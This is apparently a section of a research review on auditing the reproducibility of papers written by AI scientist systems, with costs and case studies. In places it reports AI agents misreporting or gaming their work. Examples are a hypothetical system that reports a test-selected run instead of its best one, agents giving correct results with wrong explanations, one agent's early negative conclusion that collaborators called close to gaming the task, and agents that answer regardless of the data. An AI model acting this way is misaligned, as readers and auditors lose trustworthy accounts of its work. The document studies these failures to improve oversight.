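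NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began a reproducibility programme in 2019. The programme encouraged authors to release code, invited volunteers to reproduce papers, and added a checklist about experimental procedures and computing resources. Reviewers don't have to run any code, but according to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, some reported that the checklist answers helped them assess submissions.

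Since 2019, the American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, has required authors to send their data and code to its data editor's team before publication. The team runs the code where it can and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures. When the data are confidential, the team may be able to check only the code and its documentation.

CODECHECK, which Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen described in 2021, is a procedure that any journal can adopt. Authors list the files that their code should produce. A checker runs the code, compares the new files with the originals and publishes a certificate describing what happened. The checker can ask the authors for help but doesn't judge their method.

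| Check | Who checks | What authors submit | What the checkers run | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact evaluation | A volunteer committee | Code, data and instructions | Depends on the badge, from nothing to the main experiments | The materials are available, they work, or they give the main results |
| NeurIPS checklist | Ordinary peer reviewers | Answers about the experiments, often with code | Usually nothing | The authors answered the questions |
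| Data editor | The association's own team | Data, code and documentation | The full analysis, if data and time allow | The code gives the published tables and figures |
| CODECHECK | A person who volunteers or whom the journal appoints | Code, data and a list of output files | The authors' workflow | The workflow produced the listed files at least once |

The invented complaints paper could pass all four checks. The submitted package would contain the code for runs 1 and 11, which would return 86.8% and 91.2% as reported. A checker might notice the line that drops 4,500 test complaints, but the output would still match. The package wouldn't include the better result from run 4, which the system should have reported.

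### Does shared research code run?

In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016), Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting tested whether they could obtain the code behind a paper and build it into a working program, but not whether the program gave the published results. Of 402 papers whose results depended on code, they succeeded for 32% within 30 minutes and for 48% with more effort. Including papers whose authors said the code would build raises the figure to 54%.

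In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) ran code from Harvard Dataverse, a public archive where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. They downloaded 2,109 packages containing 9,078 files in R, a programming language for statistics. They gave each package up to five hours in a fresh computing environment, with a limit of one hour per file. They tried three versions of R and counted a file as a success if it ran in any of them.

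They then repeated the test with automatic repairs. Their program removed file paths that existed only on the author's computer, standardized the text encoding and installed missing libraries.

| Outcome | Original files | Files with automatic repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without an error | 952 | 1,472 |
| Stopped with an error | 2,878 | 2,223 |
| Ran out of time | 3,829 | 3,719 |
| Success rate without the timeouts | 25% | 40% |

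These success rates exclude the files that timed out, which were about half of the total. If timeouts counted as failures, the rates would fall to 12% and 20%. The abstract reports that 56% of files crashed after the repairs, but the counts in the table give 60%.

A file that runs may still give the wrong numbers. Trisovic and colleagues randomly chose three of the 127 packages in which every file ran and tried to compare their output with the published results. In one package, two output logs were almost identical to the originals and the third differed in some decimal places. The other two packages printed numbers but could not save or display their plots. The researchers concluded that running without errors may be a good sign of reproducibility, but three packages are far too few to establish this.

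Jupyter notebooks should be easier to check, because each keeps code, explanations and output in one file. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2022) searched biomedical articles for links to notebooks and ran those they could. They repeated the search two years later and reported the new results under the same title (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023).

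| Notebooks | 2021 run | 2023 run |
|---|---|---|
| Found through the articles | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| Selected for an automatic run | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Required software installed | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as before | 245 | 879 |

Only 879 of the notebooks that reached the running stage in 2023, about one in twelve, produced output that matched the output saved in the notebook. Nobody compared the new output with the numbers in the articles, so even these notebooks could disagree with their papers.

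Most failures had mundane causes. In the 2023 run, missing or unusable software modules stopped 6,588 notebooks, and missing files or wrong file paths stopped another 1,249. These failures prevented a comparison with the original results, so they don't contradict them. Another 324 notebooks ran but gave different results, though changes in software or random numbers could explain some of the differences.

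Journals with stricter data-sharing policies seem to get better code. Trisovic and colleagues grouped journals by whether they had no policy on sharing data, encouraged it, required it, reviewed the files or verified the results. The journals with the strictest policies had the highest success rates. One of them, the *American Journal of Political Science*, checks before publication that the submitted materials produce the reported results. This is only a correlation, and strict journals may attract more careful authors. Packages from all the journals combined had a success rate of 42%, barely above the overall 40%, so a journal's archive seems to help little unless someone checks the files.

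### Leakage in civil war forecasts

The earlier figure of 294 papers with data leakage comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They collected 22 papers from 17 fields that described errors in machine-learning research, and all 22 reported leakage. An updated list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* included 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

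These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had already found errors. They also revised their counts. In their 2022 preprint, they counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but on the website they count 16. The true number of affected papers is probably much higher than the total, since most of the reviews examined only the text of papers and would have missed leaks visible only in code.

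Kapoor and Narayanan read the code in their own study of civil war forecasting. They searched for recent papers that tested civil war predictions on separate data, and found twelve with complete code and data available. Four had serious errors, and these were the only four that claimed newer machine-learning models outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had appeared in leading journals. When the errors were corrected, the newer models' advantage disappeared in three papers and nearly disappeared in the fourth.

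One of the four was a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues. It used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a civil war would begin in a given country and year. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case of peace. The random forest's AUC was 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

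Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traced the problem to the way the team had filled in missing data:

1. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The paper didn't mention this.
2. The team filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test data together.
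3. They also let the program use the outcome, war or peace, as one of its clues. It therefore filled in a country's missing test values partly according to whether a war had begun there.
4. The random forest then "predicted" wars from values that already contained information about the answer.

A simulation by Kapoor and Narayanan makes the size of the problem easier to see. They created equal numbers of war and peace cases with a single variable, which followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 for war and 0 for peace. The best possible rule is to predict war whenever the variable is above 0.5, and it is right 69% of the time. If 95% of the values are missing, an honest forecaster has to guess in those cases, so the expected accuracy is

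0.05 × 69% + 0.95 × 50% ≈ 51%

But when the researchers filled the gaps with Muchlinski and colleagues' method, measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

They then corrected the original analysis by filling the gaps in the test data using only patterns from the training data:

| Model | Published AUC | AUC when re-run | AUC without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
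| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Re-running the code would have made the paper look more trustworthy, because the random forest scored 0.95 instead of the published 0.94. The corrected scores do not reliably measure how well anyone can forecast civil wars either. Kapoor and Narayanan caution against measuring this with test data that has 95% of its values missing.

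Public code wasn't enough to expose the leak quickly. Two other groups had published critiques of the paper, and Muchlinski and colleagues had released revised code in response. Both versions of the code contained the leak, but neither critique had identified it. One of the critiques, by Yu Wang, and another of the four papers also had leaks, because they reused a dataset in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values.

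An auditor who read only Wang's code could easily have missed this leak, because it was already in the data file, and Muchlinski and colleagues had not released the code that created that file. To find such a leak, an auditor needs the provenance of the data as well as the code that uses them. The same is true when an AI scientist system builds on a dataset that another agent prepared.

### Asking the authors

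Human authors can also explain choices that aren't in the code. The STAI-X 2026 conference, for example, used agents to check the tables and figures of accepted papers, then asked authors to respond to the problems the agents found.

For each table or figure, authors first filled in a checklist with the command to run, the expected output and running time, and any part that others couldn't reproduce. One agent checked the code, and another decided whether to request action from the authors. If a human reviewer agreed, the request went to the authors through a private GitHub page. The authors could explain or fix the problem, the agents checked the response, and a human reviewer decided whether it was good enough. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved request.

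The conference sent 20 requests to the teams behind ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of the 20 were about the same paper. All ten teams changed their code, two revised their papers, and five clarified what others could reproduce or how to read the output.

The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, but this doesn't mean all 20 results were reproducible. In nine cases, the agent ran the code successfully. In six, it only confirmed that the missing code was now there. Human reviewers settled the other five, three of them after further explanation from the authors. In one of the remaining two, the agent had reported code as missing when it was elsewhere in the same project.

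The organizers also tested how much the checklists influenced the agents. They audited the same ten papers again, three times with the authors' answers and three times with blank checklists. The agents requested action from the authors in 68 of 117 assessments with the answers, compared with 84 of 117 without them. Some of the requests that disappeared were probably unnecessary, but we can't tell how many because nobody had an independent list of the real problems.

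In at least one case, the authors' instructions steered agents away from a real discrepancy. Three agents had a checklist that included building a table from saved results, and all three did so. One of the agents without the checklist traced the numbers back to the data-generating code, which used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

The risk that a checklist will misdirect an auditor is greater when an AI scientist system fills it in. A system that has overlooked a mistake can send the auditor to the wrong files without any attempt to deceive. Language models are also good at writing plausible answers. In a test of an AI assistant that evaluates NeurIPS checklists, rewriting the explanations led to more favorable evaluations even though the papers hadn't changed. An auditor should therefore use such a checklist to find files but do at least some of the search without it.

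### What carries over to AI-written papers

Submission rules should work at least as well for AI scientist systems as they do for people. A system can save an exact copy of its software environment as it runs, while a researcher may have to reconstruct the environment months after an experiment. Saving a copy would prevent many of the missing-module errors found in the notebook study, but someone still has to require it. Software had done the experiments in the AutoSOTA repositories, yet missing datasets and trained models kept Shen and colleagues from auditing many of them.

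Separate badges are also worth copying, as long as readers understand what each one means. Some AutoSOTA repositories reproduced their scores despite faulty code, while many others failed to reproduce their scores even though their code was sound. A single "verified" badge would hide this difference. One badge could show that the score was reproduced and another that the code matches the method, but neither should imply that the experiment was well designed.

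A form that asks specific questions about method could help with design. Kapoor and Narayanan propose one with 21 questions about leakage, such as why each variable is a legitimate basis for a prediction. They found it would have exposed the leaks in all four civil war papers, but they already knew about the leaks when they tested it. Authors who had made the mistakes unknowingly might have given the wrong answers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code, data and computing environment.

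Human practice offers much less guidance on discarded experiments. R has libraries that record how each result was derived from the original data, but Trisovic and colleagues found no use of them in more than 2,000 packages. Most packages contain the final analysis and little else. The established checks therefore developed without anything like an agent's full trace, and they include no standard way to review twelve runs when the paper reports two. One small precedent for using logs comes from the MLSys 2026 conference, where an agent reviewed training logs from some authors instead of repeating the full training.

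The number of papers also differs. STAI-X had 36 papers to audit, whereas the FARS system produced 166 in one continuous run. Artifact evaluation committees rely on volunteers and would struggle to keep up with several systems like FARS. Conferences could audit a random sample, or start with the papers that claim to beat an established method. The civil war study gives some support for the second approach, because all four faulty papers made such a claim, but the study is small and covers only one field.

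AI scientist systems also can't answer questions the way the STAI-X authors did. A person may remember cutting a test set to save time and forgetting to restore it. If an auditor later asks a language model about the same choice, the model can only work from saved records or make up a plausible reason. The person who submitted the paper may never have read the code. But an auditor can rerun an AI scientist system without the time limit and see whether it still cuts the test set, which is impossible with a human author who already knows what the auditor is looking for.

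## What does an audit of the records cost?

Published figures on the cost of an audit are scarce, and most are in tokens or minutes rather than dollars. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, about four characters each in English, and companies charge by the token. At plausible prices, a model can audit one paper's code and logs for tens of dollars. Paying people to check the model's flags costs more than that once there are more than a few flags per paper.

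### The parts of the bill

An auditor model reads the records, often several times. A computer re-runs the code, and a person checks whatever the model flags. Someone also has to store the records and get them ready. For one paper, this comes to

cost = V·T·p + R·h·g + F·m·w + S

- V is the number of times the model reads the records (one per vote), T is their length in millions of tokens, and p is the price per million tokens.
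- R is the number of re-runs, h is the hours each one takes, and g is the price of an hour on the machine.
- F is the number of flags, m is the hours a person needs to check one, and w is that person's hourly pay.
- S is storage and preparation.

The text in S costs almost nothing to store. A trace of five million tokens takes about 20 megabytes, which costs less than a cent a year at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. Datasets and trained models are much larger, and storing 100 gigabytes of them would cost $24 a year. This may be one reason they go missing more often than code.

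The formula leaves out the cost of building the auditor. Someone has to write the checks and test them on logs that people have labelled. If a person labels 50 logs at 20 minutes each and earns $60 an hour, the labelling costs $1,000. That is $28 per paper for a conference with 36 papers and $6 per paper for a system that produces 166.

### What researchers have measured

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, the study of the STAI-X 2026 conference, gives the most detailed figures. The organizers repeated the audit on ten papers and reassessed the authors' fixes, and in both cases they counted every token that the agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read or wrote.

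| Audit at STAI-X | Tokens per paper (average) | Time per paper (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, 36 papers | Not available | Not reported |
| Repeated full audit, 10 papers | 25.13 million | 40.1 minutes |
| Reassessment after authors replied, 10 papers | 13.09 million | 21.9 minutes |

The time for the repeated audits covers only the 30 in which the agents had the authors' checklists. Each of these took less than an hour.

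The ten papers had 39 tables and figures, so a full audit used about 6.4 million tokens for each table or figure. The total is larger than the amount of text in the papers because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it takes a new one, and every reading is counted. These papers may also have taken more work than most, because the organizers had chosen the ones with problems.

In the initial audit, the agents spent 6.34 hours running commands for all 133 tables and figures, or under three minutes each on average. But the organizers had limited each check to 30 minutes, and the agents recorded that full reproduction was infeasible within the available time or resources for 68 of the 133 results, across 27 of the 36 papers. One paper gives an estimate of six to ten hours for a single stage of its experiment. If each of the 68 results needed six hours, running them all would take 408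 hours, about 64 times as long as the agents spent running commands in the initial audit.

Re-execution can take a lot of computation even when the task is small. Meng and colleagues were able to score each program five times because their tasks were short optimization problems. But one program from AutoResearchClaw, which compared eight methods with three random seeds on several datasets before producing any score, could not finish within their budget. Meng and colleagues don't report tokens, dollars or hours for their audit, and Shen and colleagues don't report them for ReAgent in their main text.

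Human time is the least documented resource in an audit. At STAI-X, people compared every reproduced plot with the original by eye and reviewed the agents' requests, but the organizers don't report how long this took. They describe one request that an author answered within six hours and a reviewer closed within 15 hours. These are elapsed times, and the work itself may have taken minutes.

The small trial in *DiscoveryAgent* gives a rough idea of the labor. Reviewers with traces and an AI assistant needed about 17 minutes for each planted error they found. They reported a problem every seven minutes, but most of the reported problems did not match a planted error. Confirming a problem would take longer than reporting it.

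Trace lengths are also known only roughly. Kirgis and colleagues write that agents may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens of reasoning. A long DiscoveryAgent project involves tens of thousands of lines of generated code and millions of lines of logs and code, according to its developers.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI scientist system leaves a trace of five million tokens. A model reads it five times and takes a majority vote, a computer re-runs the main experiment once, and a person spends 20 minutes on each flag. The prices below are illustrative round numbers.

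| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 votes × 5 million tokens × $2 per million | $50 |
| Re-execution | 1 run × 4 hours × $2.50 an hour | $10 |
| Preparation | 5 minutes at $60 an hour | $5 |
| Confirming flags | 20 minutes at $60 an hour | $20 per flag |

The audit costs $65 before anyone reviews a flag. Most of that is the cost of having the model read 25 million tokens, which depends heavily on the model used. The same reading would cost $12.50 at $0.50 per million tokens and $250 at $10. The token count happens to be close to the STAI-X average for a full audit, although the agents there used their tokens very differently. The example leaves out the cost of the model's output, which is usually more expensive per token but much shorter than the input.

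If the auditor can raise only one flag per paper, human time never costs more than $20. But a thorough auditor checks many things. Suppose it makes 20 separate checks on a sound paper, so that every flag is a false alarm:

| False positive rate per check | False alarms per paper | Human time | Total cost | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | $4 | $69 | 6% |
| 5% | 1 | $20 | $85 | 24% |
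| 12.5% | 2.5 | $50 | $115 | 43% |
| 30% | 6 | $120 | $185 | 65% |
| 50% | 10 | $200 | $265 | 75% |

Human time costs more than the tokens used for reading once the false positive rate exceeds 12.5%. Luo and colleagues' auditor and ReAgent both had higher rates, so an auditor of similar quality that made 20 checks would cost more in human time than in tokens.

The rates in the table are after voting, but voting does not always save money. The four extra readings cost $40, as much as two human checks. If a single reading wrongly flags 30% of checks and the votes are independent, a majority vote of five readings reduces this to 16%, which saves 2.7 human checks per paper, or $55. If a single reading wrongly flags only 10%, voting saves 1.8 human checks, or $37, which is less than the extra readings cost.

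Voting is much more expensive when the auditor is an agent that runs code, because each vote is a full audit. Five votes at the STAI-X average would use about 126 million tokens per paper, or $251 at the example's price. But a single audit is not very stable. In three repeats with the same papers and checklists, the agents found that 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results needed action from the authors.

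### Does the audit cost more than the paper?

A 20-minute human check at $60 an hour costs $20, enough to pay for eight Agent Laboratory papers at $2.33 each. The $85 cost of an audit would pay for 36.

The second comparison is unfair because a run that costs $2.33 cannot produce a trace of five million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that budget covers about 1.2 million tokens for the entire project, including the agents' repeated reads.

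Reading a trace usually costs much less than producing it. An agent typically rereads its history at every step, so if it takes n steps and each adds t tokens, it processes

t(1 + 2 + … + n) = t·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. The finished trace has only n·t tokens. With 200 steps of 5,000 tokens, the agent processes about 100 million tokens and leaves a trace of one million. A model that reads this trace five times processes five million, or 5% as many.

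The real saving is smaller, because companies often charge less for text that a model has just read, and many agents shorten their history as they go. Still, for a run with many steps, reading the trace a few times should add only modestly to the cost of the research. Human time doesn't get cheaper when the research does, so checking flags by hand adds proportionally more to the cost of the cheapest papers.

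### Screening before a deep audit

Auditors can save money by first running checks that need no language model. A short program can look for missing files, compare the number of test rows with the task description, and search databases for the cited papers. Such a program would have detected that many datasets were missing from the AutoSOTA repositories before anyone paid for a full audit. But it would accept a broken file with the right name, such as the web page that ReAgent found in place of a trained model.

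The next most expensive option is a small model. Meng and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to find the reported score in each paper and resolve unclear references, and reserved the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro for judging the code. People later removed some false findings caused by errors in extracting scores, so the simpler steps still needed checking.

A small model can also decide which papers get a deep audit. Suppose it reads the trace once for $5, and it has the error rates of Luo and colleagues' auditor. If one paper in ten is faulty, it passes on about 35% of the papers. The average cost before human checks is then

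$5 + 0.348 × $65 ≈ $28

instead of $65. In exchange, about 22% of the faulty papers never reach the deep audit, however good that audit is.

If the deep audit is as accurate as ReAgent and the two stages err independently, the combination catches 64% of the faulty papers. About half of its final flags are correct, compared with 28% for ReAgent alone. This estimate also assumes that both stages look for the same fault, but these two auditors look for different ones. Their errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because an obscure fault is hard for any model to find.

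Screening therefore suits a conference that wants to direct reviewers to the most suspicious papers, but it is a poor choice when one missed fault would do serious damage.

### Sampling papers and traces

Random sampling works well for faults that a system repeats. If a share q of its papers has a certain fault and an audit catches the fault with probability d, the chance of finding it at least once in n randomly chosen papers is

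1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

The table assumes that an audit catches the fault 80% of the time.

| Share of papers with the fault | 10 papers audited | 20 papers audited | 50 papers audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 98% |
| 30% | 94% | >99% | >99% |

AI scientist systems suit this method because many of their faults come from their design. For example, AutoResearchClaw's one invented reference came from its built-in list. Auditing any one of the three papers that contained it would have exposed the problem, and correcting the list would fix later papers too.

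Sampling gives an estimate for the system but nothing definite about any paper outside the sample, so a reader who wants to rely on one of those papers still needs an audit of it. The sample also has to be random. If developers choose which papers to submit, the estimate could be far too favorable.

An auditor could also read a random sample of steps from a long trace, but this risks missing faults. Suppose a trace has 500 steps and the auditor reads 50. If the fault appears in ten steps, the chance of seeing it is about 65%. If it appears in only one, such as a single download of test data, the chance is 10%. Many faults also can't be recognized from a single step. For example, a line that reports a test score looks harmless unless the auditor has also seen the scores of the other runs.

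### Headline claims first

ScientistOne's checker extracted about 43 numerical claims per paper. Few of them matter much to a reader, so an auditor with little time can start with the main result and trace it back to its run. In the complaints example, the auditor would find run 11 in the log, then the line that records why the system selected it. Those two lines show the trimmed test set and the selection by test score.

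Checking only one result misses faults elsewhere in the paper, such as an invented side experiment. It can also give too much weight to the score. In Meng and colleagues' audit, DeepScientist's papers usually reported the right score but described a method that didn't match the code. An auditor who checks only one result should therefore confirm the number and also compare the code with the described method.

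### Is auditing cheap enough to do routinely?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis provides evidence at far lower cost than running more evaluations. They also answer the objection that refining the instructions for a model judge may require a leading model to read million-token traces several times, so an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to run more tests. They reply that the judge reads the full trace only a few times, not at every step as an agent does, and that a close reading of a few logs is more informative than additional runs.

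Kirgis and colleagues' own test of airline agents supports this. Half of the tasks were flawed, so more runs would only have made a wrong result more precise. But they acknowledge that doing log analysis well takes a lot of time and money, which they give as one reason it isn't standard practice.

Shen and colleagues had to set aside almost half of the AutoSOTA repositories, and they expect missing data, outdated software and heavy computing needs to remain a problem in large audits. If an auditor spent the same amount on every repository before finding out which ones couldn't be audited, each completed audit would cost almost twice as much. A quick check for missing files would avoid much of this waste, but the papers set aside still couldn't be audited.

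False alarms are the other obstacle. If a person needs 20 minutes per flag, the time spent for each real fault is 20 minutes divided by the precision. With ReAgent's error rates, this gives:

| Share of papers that are faulty | Correct flags | Human time per real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 59% | 34 minutes |
| 10% | 28% | 72 minutes |
| 2% | 7% | 5 hours |

Thirty-four minutes is little time to spend finding a fault in a paper that other researchers may build on. A five-hour audit may still be worthwhile for medical research but is hard to justify for every workshop paper.

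The two positions are compatible because they concern different situations. Kirgis and colleagues mainly have in mind evaluators who ran the agents themselves and already have the logs. The case for log analysis is strong for such evaluators. A conference depends on what authors submit, and it has to be fair to every author whose paper the model flags. Whether log analysis is worthwhile there depends mostly on how much of reviewers' time it takes, which the STAI-X organizers suggest future audits should record.

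## Which errors stay hidden when everything is open?

A paper by an AI scientist system can still be wrong even if the system releases its code, data, logs and full trace, and an auditor reads all of it without making a mistake. The record starts with the run, so it can't show that the data were already bad. It covers only one run, so it leaves out anything else the submitter tried. It also contains only what the agent did and wrote, which isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning was sound or what really led the agent to its answer.

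### Errors that arrive with the data

Suppose the people who labelled the customer complaints in the invented example put most complaints about late refunds under "delivery" instead of "billing". The training, validation and test data all contain the same mistake, so the classifier learns it and is marked correct for repeating it. The test score can therefore stay high, whereas random labelling mistakes would lower it. The code and logs would look correct. To find the problem, someone has to relabel a random sample of complaints without seeing the original labels.

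Zhang and Li found doubtful labels in BAISBench, a benchmark of questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. The official answers come from published studies. Of the 193 questions in the part they used, they found 22 that could be answered with a simple statistic computed from the supplied files. For four of these, the files did not support the official answer, and in one case a relevant gene was missing from the files. The official answers may still be right about the biology, but an agent that analysed the data correctly could be marked wrong. The 22 questions weren't a random sample, so four in 22 is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

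The other 18 questions are meant to test whether an agent can draw conclusions from data, yet Claude agents answered 83% of them correctly without any data, compared with 95% when they had the files. A paper that presented the 95% as a measure of skill in data analysis would be misleading even if every line of its log were accurate. A good way to test such a benchmark is to remove the input that is supposed to matter and see how far the score falls.

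Memorized test items can cause this too. If a language model's training text included a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can recall them during a run, even if the run's own code keeps training and test data strictly apart. Luo and colleagues, who invented the symbol task to avoid such contamination, judge it "almost inevitable" for existing datasets, but this is not a measured rate. An auditor can test the method on items written after the model's training ended. The new items may be harder, so a drop in score is suspicious only if it is larger than the drop for a method that could not have memorized either set.

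### Fifty runs, one submission

Suppose someone has a system carry out fifty complete research projects, each testing a different idea for improving the complaints classifier. None of the ideas works. The system behaves impeccably in every run: it tunes on the validation data, uses the test data once and reports the result honestly. It calls a gain an improvement if the gain is significant at the 5% level, so a useless idea has a 1 in 20 chance of looking like a success. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifty looks like a success is

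1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The person picks the run with the strongest result, a p-value of 0.01, submits it with its complete code and logs, and discards the other 49 runs.

Suppose someone tests fifty ideas in separate runs and submits only the run with the smallest p-value, 0.01. An auditor sees one idea and one test. The code matches the method, re-running it gives the same score, and nothing in the files is false. But if all fifty ideas were useless, the smallest p-value would still be 0.01 or lower about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), so the result is very weak evidence that the submitted idea works. A complete log would reveal this selection if all the experiments were in one run, but here the other 49 are in logs the auditor doesn't have.

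The true chance of a false success would be somewhat lower than 92%, because the runs share test data and a baseline. Fifty Agent Laboratory papers would have cost about $117 in early 2025, so cost is no obstacle.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a separate paper from their log-analysis work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that developers who test a system through blind peer review can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. They raise this as a weakness of the method but don't estimate how often it happens, and submitted records can't provide an estimate either. Yamada and colleagues' several attempts per idea are known only because they chose to disclose them.

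Re-running the winning project on the same test data won't help much, since the examples that made it look good are still there. Fresh data is a better test. If the auditor collects 5,000 new complaints and repeats the comparison, a useless idea has a 5% chance of passing, however many runs the submitter discarded. Collecting new data would be easy for a company with a steady supply of complaints but very expensive for a clinical trial.

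### A right answer with a wrong explanation

A paper's code, logs and text can all agree and still support a false explanation. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Steven Young Eulig, 2026) describes one version of this problem. Eulig gave coding agents a program that simulates particles passing a light detector in ice, and asked whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. He ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models.

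In seven of the 28 trials, the agent got a result that looked right but justified it with wrong physics. Eulig counted a result as right only if rerunning the agent's method on its own data reproduced the claimed result, so all seven cases would pass re-execution.

In four of the seven cases, a careful auditor could have found the fault, because the agent's own tables contradicted its explanation. For example, one agent claimed that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but it had measured a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at a distance of 10 metres.

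The other three are much harder to catch. The agents sensibly looked at how much of the light arrived early, but they defined "early" as the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon. By this measure, electrons had more early light at 10 metres (92% against 69% for muons), and the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst than muons. Within the first nanosecond, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

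Two invented events show how this happens:

| | Muon event | Electron event |
|---|---|---|
| Photons | 10 | 100 |
| Photons in the first nanosecond | 4 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| Time from first to last photon | 20 ns | 60 ns |
| Photons in the first quarter of that time | 5 (50%) | 95 (95%) |

The electron event has more photons, so it is more likely to include a very late one. That single photon stretches the total time, so the "first quarter" grows to 15 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the photons. The measure therefore mostly reflects the number of photons. In the simulation, the typical electron event had 114 photons and the typical muon event had 14. At 25 metres, where the counts were about equal, the difference in the measure disappeared.

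An auditor comparing the paper, code and logs would find that the code computes the stated measure, the logs contain the stated numbers, and electrons do score higher at 10 metres. But the agents misunderstood what the measure means.

Eulig proposes two tests. The first turns the explanation into a prediction for conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, then checks the prediction with existing data or one more simulation. The second recalculates the result with a measure already known to be sound. Together they flagged all seven cases, but he designed them after classifying the trials himself, so we shouldn't expect the same detection rate elsewhere.

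The split between the tests is less encouraging than the total. The prediction test caught the four cases in which the agent's own tables already contained the contradiction. The three better-hidden cases needed the second test, which works only if someone already knows the right measure, and in a real discovery nobody does. A correct prediction also doesn't prove an explanation, because a wrong explanation can lead to the same prediction.

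### Two honest records, two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues came close to comparing what expert readers find with what record checks find. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

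The worse paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that uses signals from inside such a model to detect when it becomes less accurate on new data. It tried several signals, found none that beat simpler methods and wrote a paper arguing that internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

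The other paper was about measuring and controlling a language model's personality traits. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model could pick up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way.

These reviewers seem to have read only the manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues say the authors graded the finished papers on a conference review form, and don't mention them opening the code. Nguyen asked which detector had produced one of the tables, which he could have looked up in the code, and presumed that some of the confusing details came from the agent's repository.

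The study team read the raw calls to the language model and all the code that the agents had saved, and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion look better. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Even Nguyen, who gave the lowest possible grade, praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

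So an expert reading only the PDF found serious faults in research whose records looked honest. Comparing a paper with its records can't reveal faults of this kind. The agent's own reviewing model, which saw only the PDF, had also objected that six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage. The agent responded to such criticism mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. The team's finding also depends on what counts as misrepresentation, and some of their collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result was close to gaming the task. But more logs would probably not have rescued either conclusion.

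A better experiment could address each fault. For the alarm, the agent could have created a change that an internal signal ought to detect and checked that its procedure detected it. If the procedure missed this known effect, its failure to find unknown ones would be weak evidence that none existed. For the personality traits, people who didn't know how each model had been trained could have rated the model's answers.

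### Did the answer come from the data?

An agent can load a dataset, analyse it properly and still report an answer it would have given regardless of the data. Zhang and Li tested for this by changing the data. For each of the 18 BAISBench questions, they chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, then made three altered versions of the files and recalculated the statistic on each to confirm that the edit had worked.

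One question asked which gene marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The official answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. Sixteen runs, covering five models and three kinds of agent software, gave these answers:

| Data | Edit | Answer the data support | Answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1: 16 |
| Harmless change | New order of cells and genes, new names for cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1: 16 |
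| Evidence withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1: 16 |
| Evidence flipped | PECAM1 and PAX7 values swapped in every cell | PAX7 | PECAM1: 11, PAX7: 5 |

Only three of the 16 runs with PECAM1 deleted reported that the data couldn't answer the question, and all three still chose PECAM1. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the gene as missing and picked it as "the only option left".

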